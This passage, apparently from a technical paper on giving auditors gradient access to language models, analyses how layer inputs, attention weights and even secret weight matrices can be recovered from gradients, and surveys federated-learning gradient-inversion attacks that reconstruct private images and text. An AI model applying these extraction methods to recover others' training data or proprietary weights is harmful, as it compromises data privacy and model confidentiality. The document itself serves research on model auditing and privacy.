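If the loss covers only the prediction after the last token, earlier tokens in the last block can affect it only through their keys and values. Their inputs to that block's W_o and MLP matrices therefore do not appear in the gradient. The auditor can get around this by cutting the text off after the token of interest, because a token's activations in a causal model do not depend on later tokens.

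Near-certain predictions are common. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving competition maths problems. For 50.64% of them, the entropy of the prediction (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) was below 0.01. This means the top token had a probability above 0.998, so the error is tiny if that token is the target.

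In exact arithmetic, the size of a nonzero error doesn't affect the direction of x in the gradient, even when the error is tiny. Geiping and colleagues found that trained networks have much smaller gradients than untrained ones, but that the gradients' directions still contained recognisable images. An auditor can also make the error large by choosing an unlikely target, as described earlier. If the model is confident, one entry of the error is then close to 1 and another is close to −1.

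Rounding turns small errors into zeros. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, analyse a bug in standard implementations that *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) first described. The softmax adds the other tokens' combined contribution to 1, and if that contribution is small enough, the sum rounds to 1. The target's probability is then exactly 1, and its entry in the error is exactly 0. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, this happens once the target's logit leads the other tokens combined by about 5.5, which corresponds to a probability of only 99.6%. In 32-bit arithmetic, the threshold is 16.6. The other entries of the error stay nonzero, because floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near zero than near one.

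This rounding damages the errors more than the activations. At the output layer, the remaining rows of G are still multiples of the hidden state, and the auditor can restore the target's row because it must equal minus the sum of the others. But the vector backpropagated from the output layer is missing the target token's embedding, normally its largest part, so every error below that layer points in the wrong direction. The layer inputs are still recoverable, because G is an outer product with x whatever δ is. Barron and colleagues fix the bug by calculating the target's entry from the others.

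### Quantities that no weight matrix multiplies

Weight gradients contain the inputs to weight matrices, so any other activation has to be inferred. The previous section did this for the vectors inside the gated MLP. Attention weights, the proportions in which a head averages the values of different tokens, are harder to infer.

They can be calculated in the last block if the loss covers only the final prediction. Write α_s for the weight that one head gives to token s, and a_s for that token's normalised hidden state. The head's output is the sum of each value multiplied by its weight. If e is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, the derivative with respect to token s's value is α_s e. The head's rows in the gradient of W_v are therefore

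Σ_s (α_s e) a_sᵀ = e (Σ_s α_s a_s)ᵀ

This is a single outer product, even though the text has many tokens, and it contains the attention-weighted average of the hidden states. The auditor can get each a_s by cutting the text off after token s and using the gradient of W_q (or of W_v for the first token). The auditor can then find the attention weights by solving a linear system.

For example, suppose the two tokens of a text have hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the average is a multiple of (2, −1). That vector is 0.5 times the first plus 1.5 times the second, so the head gives the tokens weights of 0.25 and 0.75 when scaled to sum to 1. The weights will be wrong if the lengths of the hidden states are wrong. The signs of the hidden states matter less, because weights are positive and a negative solution shows that one vector needs flipping.

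The auditor can recover the scores that go into the softmax only up to a constant, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the attention weights. The method also assumes that each head has its own values. In Llama-3-8B, four heads share each set of values, so their averages are mixed together. In lower blocks, many tokens can affect the loss through their own attention outputs, so the auditor would first have to separate their contributions.

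The size of the hidden state before normalisation is harder to recover from gradients. The states (3, 4) and (6, 8) are identical after normalisation, so any matrix that follows receives the same input from both. Size does affect the errors, because a given change to a larger hidden state moves its direction less, and doubling the state halves the derivative passed back through the normalisation step. But to infer the size from this, the auditor would need the derivative on the other side of the step, which depends on secret weights. An auditor with access to activations can read the size directly and use it to decide how large a vector to add when trying to change the model's behaviour.

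### Reading and intervening

An auditor cannot change a model's activations using gradients alone. Activation patching and steering (adding a vector to a model's activations while it generates text) both require write access. Read-only access to activations doesn't allow them either, so this limitation is no reason to prefer read-only access to gradients. An auditor can at least use gradients to predict the effects of small changes.

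Those predictions fail for large changes because the error formula extends a straight line from the model's current state. Attention gives a clear example. If a token has weight α and its score rises by Δ, its new weight is

αe^Δ / (1 − α + αe^Δ)

When a weight α's score changes by Δ, the first-order prediction for the new weight is α + α(1 − α)Δ. If α is 0.001 and the score rises by 6.9, the prediction is 0.008, but the true weight is 0.5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule that a small weight becomes large only after its score has changed by about log(1/α).

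How much this matters depends on the intervention. In the same paper, patching a whole hidden state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, so most of the effect did not involve changes in attention. Directions trained to change the output, by contrast, worked largely through the attention weights at the position where the answer appears. An auditor looking for the most effective way to alter a behaviour is therefore more likely to encounter this kind of error than one who swaps in activations from another prompt.

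When the change is small enough that the curve is smooth, the leading error grows with the square of the change, so halving the change cuts the error to about a quarter. Zhang and Wang traced most of this error to the downstream layers. They measured a curvature for the whole network 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by its true effect on the names task. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so an auditor using only gradients might never have looked at it.

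### Averaging, clipping and noise

The discussion so far assumes that the developer returns exact gradients for one input. Training systems often average gradients over a batch, clip them and add noise, and a developer might do the same to the gradients it gives an auditor.

After averaging over examples, a row of G no longer corresponds to a single input. If one unit has errors of 0.2 and 0.6 on inputs (1, 2) and (3, 0), dividing its summed row by its summed bias gradient gives (2.5, 0.5), which is a quarter of the first input plus three quarters of the second. Bouros and Liavas show that the result is always a mixture whose coefficients sum to one, though some may be negative. If the two errors cancel, the divisor is zero and the division can't recover even a mixture.

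Clipping limits the length of the gradient, usually by multiplying every entry by the same factor when the length exceeds a threshold. This removes information about the size of the errors, so the auditor can no longer tell which of two texts had the stronger effect. The auditor can still recover x in a layer with a bias, because dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels the factor.

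At the output layer, clipping removes the length of the hidden state but not the probabilities. The two gradients with different targets may have different clipping factors, but the auditor can find the ratio of these factors by comparing the gradients' rows for any third token. The auditor can then bring both gradients to the same scale, subtract one from the other, and divide one of them by the difference to get the probabilities. If the developer reports the clipping factor, the auditor can also recover the length.

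Noise affects every entry, but an outer product is highly redundant, since each row is another copy of x. An auditor who knows δ can combine the rows as

x ≈ Gᵀδ / ‖δ‖²

which gives more weight to rows with larger errors. If the noise in each entry of G has standard deviation σ, the noise in each entry of x is σ/‖δ‖. At the output layer, with a confident model and an unlikely target, ‖δ‖ is about 1.4, so x is less noisy than the gradient itself. Small errors are the first to disappear. The auditor can also send the same text repeatedly and average the answers, unless the developer limits queries or reuses the same noise.

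Experiments in federated learning suggest that it takes a lot of noise to hide the inputs. Wang, Liang and He added noise to the last layer's gradient for 100 images and still recovered every label until the variance reached 0.1, when accuracy fell to 45%. Bouros and Liavas clipped gradients to a length of 1 and tried to reconstruct batches of 32 images. In a three-layer network, some images were recognisable until the noise had about as much energy as the gradient. In VGG-16, a larger image classifier, some were still recognisable when the noise had about 32 times as much energy as the gradient. These attacks used the network's weights, so an auditor without them would probably do worse on a batch, although a single token's gradient is much easier to attack.

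### When gradient access contains read access

For one token and one weight matrix, an auditor can recover the layer input from an exact gradient if the error has at least one entry that is still nonzero after rounding and the auditor can find the input's length and sign. A bias gradient provides both, as does knowing any one nonzero entry of the input. At the output layer, the loss or a second target is enough. Without the length and sign, the gradient determines only the line along which the input lies. If the error is zero, the gradient contains no information about the input.

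Gradient access does not give read access to the whole model, even when both conditions hold at every matrix. Gradients omit the size of the hidden state before normalisation and the absolute attention scores, and recovering the attention weights below the last block depends on separating the tokens. A developer who wants gradients to replace activations would have to return these quantities separately.

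## Whether a gradient summed over many tokens can be taken apart

An auditor with activation access receives a separate vector for every token of a text. The gradient that a developer ordinarily computes for the same text is a sum with one outer product per token:

G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δ_T x_Tᵀ

Here T is the number of tokens, and x_t and δ_t are the layer input and the error at token t. Although a single outer product determines both of its vectors up to scale, a sum of several outer products does not determine the individual products.

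### What the sum determines

Each row of G is a sum of the inputs weighted by the errors at one output. The rows therefore lie in the span of the inputs, and Katz and colleagues prove that the rank of G is at most T. The rank equals T if the inputs are linearly independent and the error vectors are too. In that case the rows span the same space as the inputs, so an auditor can compute that space exactly from G.

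The rank is lower when the inputs are linearly dependent. An extreme case is a text of one token repeated many times. Llama models encode positions only inside attention, so every copy of the token starts with the same vector. Attention then averages identical values, which gives the same result whatever the attention weights are, so the copies stay identical in every block. The gradient of each matrix therefore has rank at most one, however long the text is.

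Knowing the span is much less useful than knowing the inputs. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, these three pairs of tokens all produce the same weight gradient, the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

| Inputs | Errors | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) and (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |

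The bias gradient is the sum of the errors. If it is (1, 1), the auditor can rule out the pair of inputs (1, 1) and (0, 1). But even with both the weight and bias gradients, the auditor cannot tell whether the first token's input was (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5).

The same ambiguity exists at any size. Write G as a product LR, where L has T columns and R has T rows. (L is a matrix here, not the loss.) The columns of L could be the errors and the rows of R could be the inputs. But for any invertible T × T matrix Q,

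LR = (LQ)(Q⁻¹R)

so the columns of LQ and the rows of Q⁻¹R fit the gradient equally well. A theorem in *SPEAR* states that if the true inputs and errors both have rank T, exactly one Q turns a given factorisation into the true one. The difficulty is finding it. For a single token, Q is one number, which is the scale ambiguity. For 100 tokens, Q has 10,000 entries, and a bias gradient supplies only 100 equations for them.

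Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *ARES* with a different count of the unknowns. They treat each input vector as one unknown, so N inputs to a layer with k outputs give N(k + 1) unknowns but only k equations.

Collecting more gradients on the same text does not by itself help separate the tokens. W_q, W_k and W_v share their inputs, and a new target changes only the errors. Another set of inputs with the same span would therefore produce all of the same gradients if each set of errors changed to match.

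Dividing the rows of G by the bias gradient gives mixtures of the inputs. Bouros and Liavas describe how these mixtures lie on the line through the inputs if there are two, and on a plane if there are three. In general, they lie in the affine hull of the inputs, which normally has one dimension fewer than the span. In the example, the divided rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the line through them contains every point whose entries add up to 1. The bias gradient excluded only one of the alternatives because (0.5, 0.5) is on this line and (1, 1) is not.

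An auditor can use the span to rule out a direction that a probe looks for. If the direction is perpendicular to the span, no token's input has any component in that direction. Otherwise, the auditor knows that at least one token's input has such a component, but not which token's or how large it is.

Long texts remove even this information. In Llama-3-8B, the inputs to every matrix except W_down have 4,096 entries, so 4,096 tokens with linearly independent inputs span the whole space, and G no longer rules out any input. The gradients of W_k and W_v reach their maximum rank after only 1,024 tokens, because these matrices have 1,024 outputs. W_q has the same inputs but 4,096 outputs, so its gradient is more useful for long texts. It omits only the first token, whose query never affects the loss.

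### Knowledge that separates the terms

Researchers in federated learning have separated such sums by using prior knowledge of the inputs or errors. Many of their experiments use images. In a fully connected network, each image in a batch contributes one outer product, so separating the gradient of 20 images is the same algebraic problem as separating the gradient of 20 tokens.

The attack in *SPEAR* relies on the zeros that ReLU functions produce in the error vectors. In a newly initialised network, about half the entries of each error vector are exactly zero. A wrong Q mixes several error vectors, and the mixture usually has a zero only where all of them do. In the example above, the errors (1, 0) and (0, 1) contain two zeros, while each of the alternative pairs contains one.

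To find the column of Q for one image, the attack picks T − 1 rows of L at random and computes the direction perpendicular to all of them. If the image's errors are zero at those T − 1 outputs, this direction is the correct column up to scale. To check the direction, the attack multiplies L by it and counts the zeros in the result. About half the entries are zero if the direction is correct, and far fewer if it is wrong.

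A random choice of rows works for a given image about once in 2^(T−1) tries, so each additional image nearly doubles the work. A batch of 16 takes about 180,000 guesses on average. With 20 images and a six-layer network of 200 units per layer, the attack recovered 99% of batches exactly, apart from rounding. These included batches of 720 by 720 pixel photographs, which took less than three minutes each. With 24 images the success rate fell to 63%, because more searches reached their limit of two billion guesses. A combined version first runs Geiping and colleagues' method to estimate where the zeros are. In a wider network, it recovered six out of ten batches of 100 images.

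The attack also works on the inputs to deeper layers, which are the ones an auditor would want. For the fifth layer of an untrained six-layer network, it recovered 83% of batches of 20 and took 70 minutes per batch. After 5,000 training steps, it recovered over 95% and took less than a minute per batch.

An auditor without the layer's weights could carry out most of this procedure. The attack uses the weights only in its final selection step, where it computes each candidate's outputs and checks that they are negative where the errors are zero. The auditor could instead keep the sparsest set of independent directions, which typically includes most of the correct ones. The activation function is a bigger obstacle, because SiLU almost never produces an exact zero. Bouros and Liavas note that the guarantees of exact recovery do not directly extend to such functions, either for this attack or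 for SPEAR++, a more scalable successor.

Kariyappa and colleagues' Cocktail Party Attack is named after the problem of separating the voices at a party using recordings from several microphones. Each row of G is like one recording, and each input is like one voice. A mixture of independent signals tends to have values closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves do, so the attack searches for combinations of the rows that look as little like a bell curve as possible. This search uses the gradient and not the weights, and it does not depend on zeros in the errors.

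Bouros and Liavas reran the Cocktail Party Attack on the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, an image classifier. The average cosine similarity between the recovered and true layer inputs was 0.948 for batches of 16 images and 0.919 for batches of 256, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. *SPEAR* reports a separate comparison on the same classifier with 16 images, with similarities of 0.939 for the Cocktail Party Attack and 0.984 for its own method.

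Of these attacks, the Cocktail Party Attack comes closest to what an auditor needs, because it recovers layer inputs from the gradient alone. But it assumes the inputs are statistically independent. That assumption is reasonable for unrelated photographs and much less so for the tokens of one text, since attention carries information from earlier tokens into later ones.

Bouros and Liavas's attack searches for a batch of images whose gradient matches the observed one, as Geiping and colleagues' attack did, but adds a penalty for distance from the span or the affine hull. On batches of 128 small photographs, with leaky ReLU functions, the perceptual error was 0.406 without the penalty, 0.127 with the span penalty and 0.092 with the affine hull penalty. On batches of 16, the span gave a lower error than the affine hull, 0.030 against 0.054, even though the affine hull is the smaller set.

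Knowing the labels also greatly improved recovery in their VGG-16 experiments. When they restricted the search to the span of 256 images, the similarity between recovered and true layer inputs rose from 0.614 without the labels to 0.957 with them. An auditor always knows the targets, but lacks the weights that this search requires.

### Using a finite vocabulary

Text has a finite vocabulary, so an attacker can test candidate vectors by checking whether they lie in the span of the layer's inputs. If T is smaller than the width of the layer, a random vector has essentially no chance of lying in that span, so a candidate that does is almost certainly one of the inputs.

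*DAGER* (2024) describes an attack built on this span check. The server computes the first block's input for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens whose inputs lie within a small distance of the span. It then builds the sentences one token at a time, running each candidate opening through the first block and checking whether the result lies in the span from the second block's gradient. This works because causal masking prevents a token's vectors from depending on later tokens.

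In one test on GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 entries, a batch of 32 sentences contained 391 tokens. The first check cut the roughly 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second left exactly the 32 correct ones. On Llama-2-7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, the attack recovered at least 98% of the tokens in batches of 128 sentences from three datasets. The attack fails at smaller batch sizes on GPT-2 because its layers are narrower. For film reviews, recovery on GPT-2 fell from 98% with 32 sentences to 2.8% with 64.

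These batches were much larger than most earlier attacks on text could handle. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) lists four earlier attacks that rely on optimisation, with maximum batch sizes of 1 to 8.

The attack recovers much more text when it can build sentences one token at a time. BERT is an encoder, so every token can attend to every other, and the attacker cannot check the opening of a sentence without the rest. For batches of eight short sentences, *DAGER* reports that the attack recovered all the tokens on GPT-2 but only 67.8% on BERT.

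The span check is also fragile, because rounding moves the true inputs slightly out of the computed span. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no check with a gradual search. It adjusts a token's embedding until the vectors computed from it in the first 15 layers are as close as possible to the spans from those layers' gradients, then picks the nearest real token. In tests on Google's language model Gemma-3-4B, with batches of four 16-token texts, storing the gradients in bfloat16 lowered recovery from 99.1% to 94.5%. The original span check recovered nothing from the same gradients.

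Adding noise also hurt the original span check more than the gradual search. For a single text, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 per entry reduced the span check's recovery from 93.7% to zero, while the gradual search still recovered 97.4%. With a hundred times as much noise, the gradual search recovered 71.1% of a single text but only 19.4% of a batch of eight.

Tokens are harder to recover from a gradient summed over several texts than from the gradient of one long text. In another test with noise, Kalikman and colleagues kept the total at 128 tokens and recovered 91.2% when the tokens came from one text, but only 39.7% when they came from eight. An auditor who receives per-example gradients therefore avoids some of this difficulty.

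To handle mixed texts, *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) uses the spans to generate whole candidate sentences, computes the gradient of each, and selects the few whose weighted sum best fits the observed gradient. On GPT-J-6B, with 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens, it scored 76.4 out of 100 for recovering tokens in the right order, compared with 31.6 for the attack from *DAGER*. This method separates the sentences in a batch, but separating the internal vectors of the tokens within a sentence requires running the model again.

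These text attacks all recover the tokens in the text, which the auditor already knows. The auditor wants the vectors deep inside the model, and cannot compute candidates for them without the weights. The span check could still be useful if the developer returns activations as well as gradients, because an activation that lies outside the gradient's span by more than rounding error does not belong to the run that produced the gradient.

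### Choosing the weights to separate the inputs

Gong and colleagues study a dishonest server that prepares the network in advance. The server gives every output of a fully connected layer the same weights but a different bias, so the outputs all compute the same weighted sum of an input but start to respond at different thresholds. The image with the largest sum activates some outputs that no other image does. For any of these outputs, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives that image's layer input. The server then subtracts the image's contribution from the remaining rows of the weight gradient and moves on to the next image.

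The attack then reconstructs the image from the layer input, using the prepared weights of the earlier layers. Gong and colleagues measured the quality of the reconstructed images by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. On ImageNet photographs, the attack scored 104.9 with batches of 32 and 41.6 with batches of 256. The best earlier attack they tested scored 19.1 and 14.9, respectively.

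The attacks need very different amounts of access to the weights:

| Attack | What separates the inputs | Weights required |
|---|---|---|
| *SPEAR* | Exact zeros from ReLU | The layer's own, in the final step |
| Cocktail Party Attack | Statistical independence | None for layer inputs |
| Bouros and Liavas | A matching gradient, with a span or affine-hull constraint | All the layers in the search |
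| *DAGER* | A finite vocabulary | The embeddings and first block |
| Kalikman and colleagues | A finite vocabulary and several layers' spans | The embeddings and early blocks |
| Li and Li | A small number of sentences | The whole model |
| Gong and colleagues | Thresholds built into the network | The power to set them |

### Texts that isolate a token

A federated-learning server may be able to choose the weights but not the data. An auditor can choose the text and perhaps which predictions the loss covers. In some parts of the model, the auditor's choices reduce the sum to a single term.

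The gradient is easiest to take apart in the last block. If the loss covers only the prediction after token t, the gradients of that block's W_o and MLP matrices come from token t alone, as described earlier. So does the gradient of W_q, because only token t's query affects that prediction. The auditor can get the inputs for every token by moving the loss along the text one position at a time. This takes T backward passes, whereas access to activations would reveal the same inputs, with their scales, in one forward pass.

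The auditor also has to give the last token a target. Kalikman and colleagues point out that under the usual next-token loss, the last token has nothing to predict and no later token to influence. It therefore contributes nothing to the gradients inside the model, and nobody can recover its inputs from them.

In the second-to-last block, moving the loss is no longer enough to isolate one token's contribution to the gradient. The last block's keys and values carry information from all the earlier tokens to position t, and errors flow back to those tokens along the same paths, so the gradient is again a sum over many tokens.

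A one-token text avoids this problem in every block. In Llama models, the first block's attention input depends only on the token. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so an auditor could send each token on its own and read its attention input from the gradient of W_v. The auditor would then know the first block's attention inputs for any text, up to scale.

From the second block on, the inputs depend on the context, and an auditor testing for something like deception needs prompts longer than one token. Gemma's tokeniser also puts a start marker before each text, so a one-token text becomes two tokens unless the developer lets the auditor leave the marker out.

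For longer texts, the auditor can use growing prefixes. They request the gradient for the first token, then for the first two tokens, and so on. Under causal masking, each token keeps the same input however the text continues, so each prefix normally adds one new direction to the span. (Keeping the full text and moving the loss gives the same spans, because tokens after the prediction have no error.)

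Suppose the first two inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 0). The first gradient shows that the first input lies along the first axis. The second gradient shows that both inputs lie in the plane of the first two axes. The second input could equally be (3, 4, 0), (0, 4, 0) or (−7, 4, 0), since these differ only by multiples of the first input. In general, the gradients determine each new input only up to scale and the addition of any linear combination of the earlier inputs.

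Bias gradients narrow this down a little. They determine the first input exactly but only restrict the second to the line through (1, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 0). This rules out (0, 4, 0) but allows (2, 2, 0), halfway between the two inputs.

Prefixes remove about half of the ambiguity. Each new input can combine only the original input at its position and earlier ones, so half of the off-diagonal entries of Q must be zero. For 100 tokens, this leaves 5,050 unknown numbers instead of 10,000, or 4,950 instead of 9,900 with bias gradients. Knowing the true lengths of the inputs would add only one equation per token.

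The auditor learns, up to scale, the part of each new input that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. This is enough to apply a probe whose direction is also perpendicular to the earlier inputs. For other probes, the missing part of the input can change the result, and it can be most of the vector when two tokens have similar inputs.

Using growing prefixes also requires precise gradients, because the auditor finds each new direction by comparing two computed spans. The bfloat16 results for the span check suggest that an auditor should ask for 32-bit gradients.

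Some architectures make the sums shorter. A mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs, called experts, in a block and sends each token to only a few of them. If it sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, each expert receives about six tokens on average from a text of 100 tokens. The gradient of an expert that receives only one token is a single outer product, even if the text is long. The attention matrices still process every token, so their gradients remain sums over the whole text.

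In an ordinary model, an auditor who has only the summed gradients cannot generally recover each token's input below the last block without first recovering some of the weights. The developer could return the separate vectors x_t and δ_t instead of the sum, because backpropagation computes them for every token before adding up their products.

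## How inputs and errors determine the weights

Suppose the developer returns each token's layer input and error separately, or the auditor isolates them. The weight matrix maps the layer input to the layer's output on the forward pass, and its transpose maps the error to another derivative on the backward pass. Each relation gives the auditor linear equations in the secret weights, and enough of these equations determine the matrix.

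### Forward and backward equations

On the forward pass, a layer without a bias computes z = Wx. An auditor who sees both x and z has one equation for every entry of z. On the backward pass, the same matrix, transposed, turns the error at the layer's output into the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's input:

δ_in = Wᵀδ_out

Here δ_out is the vector called δ until now. An auditor who sees both derivatives has one equation for every entry of δ_in, which gives a second way to measure the entries of W. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) explains that using W in both the forward and backward passes puzzles neuroscientists, because the brain has no known way to keep feedback connections equal to forward ones.

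Take a secret matrix with rows (1, 2, 0) and (3, −1, 4). The auditor sees the input (1, 1, 0) produce the output (3, 2), so the first two entries of the top row add up to 3 and the first two of the bottom row add up to 2. The auditor also sees the error (1, 1) produce δ_in = (4, 1, 4), so the three columns add up to 4, 1 and 4. One of these five equations is redundant, because the first two columns must have the same total whether the auditor adds by row or by column. Four independent equations for six entries leave two unknowns, p and q, and every matrix of this form fits:

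| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + p | 2 − p | q |
| 3 − p | −1 + p | 4 − q |

A second input, (0, 0, 1), has the output (0, 4), which shows that q is 0 but leaves p unknown. A second error, (1, 0), selects the top row, so δ_in is (1, 2, 0) and both p and q must be 0.

For a matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns, r_x linearly independent inputs give d_out·r_x equations, and r_δ independent errors give d_in·r_δ. Each pairing of an input with an error makes one equation redundant, because δ_out·z equals δ_in·x whatever W is. Subtracting the independent equations from the number of entries leaves

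(d_out − r_δ)(d_in − r_x)

unknowns. Malešević and Radičić (2011), in *Reproductive and non-reproductive solutions of the matrix equation AXB=C*, give the general solution of such a pair of equations and credit it to Ben-Israel and Greville. In the notation used here, it is

W = W₀ + (I − P_δ) Y (I − P_x)

where W₀ is any matrix that fits, Y is arbitrary, and P_δ and P_x project onto the spans of the errors and the inputs. So the part of W that stays unknown responds only to directions perpendicular to every input seen, and its outputs are perpendicular to every error seen.

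The count of unknowns reaches zero only when one of its two factors does. In an MLP whose hidden state has 4,096 entries and whose wide vector has 16,384, W_down is a 4,096-by-16,384 matrix with 67 million entries. The auditor needs 16,384 independent inputs to determine this matrix from activations alone, or 4,096 independent errors to determine it from the backward equations. Having half of each, 8,192 inputs and 2,048 errors, leaves a quarter of the matrix unknown. Even 16,383 inputs and 4,095 errors leave one number unknown.

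W_up in the same MLP has the opposite shape, so 4,096 inputs determine it, whereas the backward equations would need 16,384 errors. Using errors therefore requires fewer examples only when a matrix has more input dimensions than output dimensions.

### Which pairs the auditor sees

The count assumes complete pairs. Activation access supplies the forward pairs if the developer returns each matrix's output as well as its input. For W_o and W_down, the auditor can compute the output by subtracting the hidden state before the residual sum from the hidden state after it. For W_gate, the auditor needs g, the vector before the nonlinear function. s(g) alone would leave some entries ambiguous, since SiLU takes every value between −0.28 and 0 twice.

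Backward pairs take more work because a weight gradient contains δ_out but not δ_in. The auditor has to reconstruct δ_in from the errors at neighbouring matrices. In a plain network, the error at the layer below is δ_in multiplied by the slopes of the activation function. An auditor who has the activations can compute these slopes and divide by them to recover δ_in, except in entries where the slope is zero, as in an inactive ReLU.

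In a gated MLP, the same division gives δ_in for W_down, which is the derivative with respect to the wide vector m. The error at W_up is this derivative multiplied by s(g), so an auditor who can read g can divide that error by s(g). The result is reliable unless s(g) is close to zero.

W_gate and W_up are harder to determine because the derivative for the hidden state halfway through the block (the error at W_o) is a sum of two parts. One comes through the residual connection and equals the error at W_down. The other comes through the MLP. Subtracting the error at W_down from the error at W_o leaves the MLP part, which is W_gateᵀδ_gate + W_upᵀδ_up passed through the backward step of the normalisation. This gives the auditor one equation for the two matrices together, as if they were a single matrix with twice as many rows.

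Root-mean-square normalisation discards the length of the hidden state, so its backward step removes the error's component along the hidden state. An auditor with activations can restore this component, because its coefficient depends only on δ_out·z, which the forward pair already supplies. The auditor can also recover the learned gains by comparing one token's hidden state before and after normalisation, except for gains where the hidden state's entry is zero.

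The auditor can find W_q, W_k and W_v the same way, using the errors at the previous block's W_down and at W_o. On a one-token text, the queries and keys have zero error, so the equation contains only W_v. To find W_o, the auditor must first work out the derivative with respect to the averaged values from the errors at W_v and the attention weights. In Llama-3-8B, where four heads share each set of values, this takes at least four tokens with different attention patterns.

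| Matrix in Llama-3-8B | Outputs × inputs | Independent inputs needed | Independent errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_q, W_k and W_v together | 6,144 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 6,144 |
| W_v alone, on one-token texts | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| W_o | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| W_gate and W_up together | 28,672 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 28,672 |
| W_down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 14,336 | 4,096 |

An auditor who has only activations therefore needs at least 14,336 tokens to determine every matrix in a block, because W_down requires that many. An auditor who also has the errors can do so with 4,096 sufficiently varied tokens, because their inputs determine the first six matrices and their errors determine W_down.

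Enough independent errors do exist. Every error in the model starts at the output layer, and Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, point out that this layer can pass back at most as many independent directions as the hidden state has entries, which for W_down is exactly the number required. (If the auditor keeps one text and one prediction and only varies the target, the final normalisation leaves 4,095 directions at the last block's W_down. A second text supplies the other.)

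Godey and Artzi also found that, in five families of models, 95% to 99% of the error's norm lay in directions that the output layer does not pass back. They argue that this loss makes training less efficient. The loss matters less to an auditor, who needs many independent directions more than a large norm. The lost part also remains in the output layer's own weight gradient because, as *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) notes, it still trains that layer.

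Expert routing leaves fewer forward equations for each expert. In a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, collecting 4,096 inputs for every expert takes at least 65,536 tokens, and may take many more because a router that sends similar tokens to the same expert gives that expert similar inputs. The model also adds the outputs of the eight experts, so an auditor who sees only the hidden states has one equation for eight matrices. The backward pass gives a separate equation for each expert, because each expert receives the same derivative multiplied by its own routing weight and has its own δ_in. The auditor can get δ_in from the error at that expert's W_up.

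### When only directions are known

An auditor who has gradients but no activations often knows the input and error vectors of a bias-free layer only up to scale. Determining the weights then takes about one more example than it would if the scales were known, even though every example adds new unknown scale factors.

Let the secret matrix have rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The auditor knows only the line along which each output lies:

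| Input | True output | Direction the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |

From the first two examples, the columns of W are λ₁(1, 0) and λ₂(1, 3) for some unknown factors λ₁ and λ₂. The third output is the sum of the columns, (λ₁ + λ₂, 3λ₂), and it must point along (1, 1), so λ₁ = 2λ₂. The auditor now knows W up to one overall factor and needs one true length to find it.

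The same argument works at any size if W is injective, meaning that different inputs always have different outputs. Suppose we have d_in independent inputs and one more that combines all of them with nonzero coefficients. Because W is injective, the first d_in outputs are also independent, so the last output is a unique combination of them. Comparing the coefficients for the last output with those for the last input gives the ratios between all the unknown factors. The argument still works if the inputs' lengths are unknown, because each one combines with the unknown length of its output into a single factor.

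A matrix with fewer outputs than inputs cannot be injective, and then it takes slightly more examples. Each direction gives d_out − 1 equations, and W has d_in·d_out − 1 unknowns apart from the overall factor, so the auditor needs at least

d_in + (d_in − 1)/(d_out − 1)

examples, rounded up. For the W_v of Llama-3-8B, this comes to 4,101. An auditor could collect these pairs from gradients alone, since on a one-token text the gradients of W_v and W_o contain the directions of W_v's input and output. The vocabulary has far more than 4,101 tokens to try, so gradients alone should determine W_v up to one factor, provided the inputs are varied enough.

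The backward equations of W_down use its transpose, which has more outputs than inputs and is normally injective. If the scales are unknown, the number of errors needed rises from 4,096 to 4,097.

### The output layer

At the output layer, two gradients on the same text with different targets give the exact final hidden state f and all the predicted probabilities, as shown earlier. These are almost a forward pair. The only thing missing is the absolute level of the logits, because softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount. Ratios of probabilities remove that unknown:

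log(p_v / p_u) = (w_v − w_u)·f

where w_v and w_u are the rows of the output matrix for tokens v and u. Each text gives one such equation for every token v, with u as a fixed reference token. Once the auditor has as many independent hidden states as f has entries, the equations determine the difference between any two rows.

Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden state with two entries. On one text, f is (2, −1) and the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). On another, f is (1, 1) and the probabilities are (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Writing w₁ − w₃ as (a, b), the two texts give

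2a − b = log 7 = 1.95
a + b = log 1 = 0

so w₁ − w₃ is (0.65, −0.65). The same calculation for the second token gives w₂ − w₃ = (0.46, 0.23).

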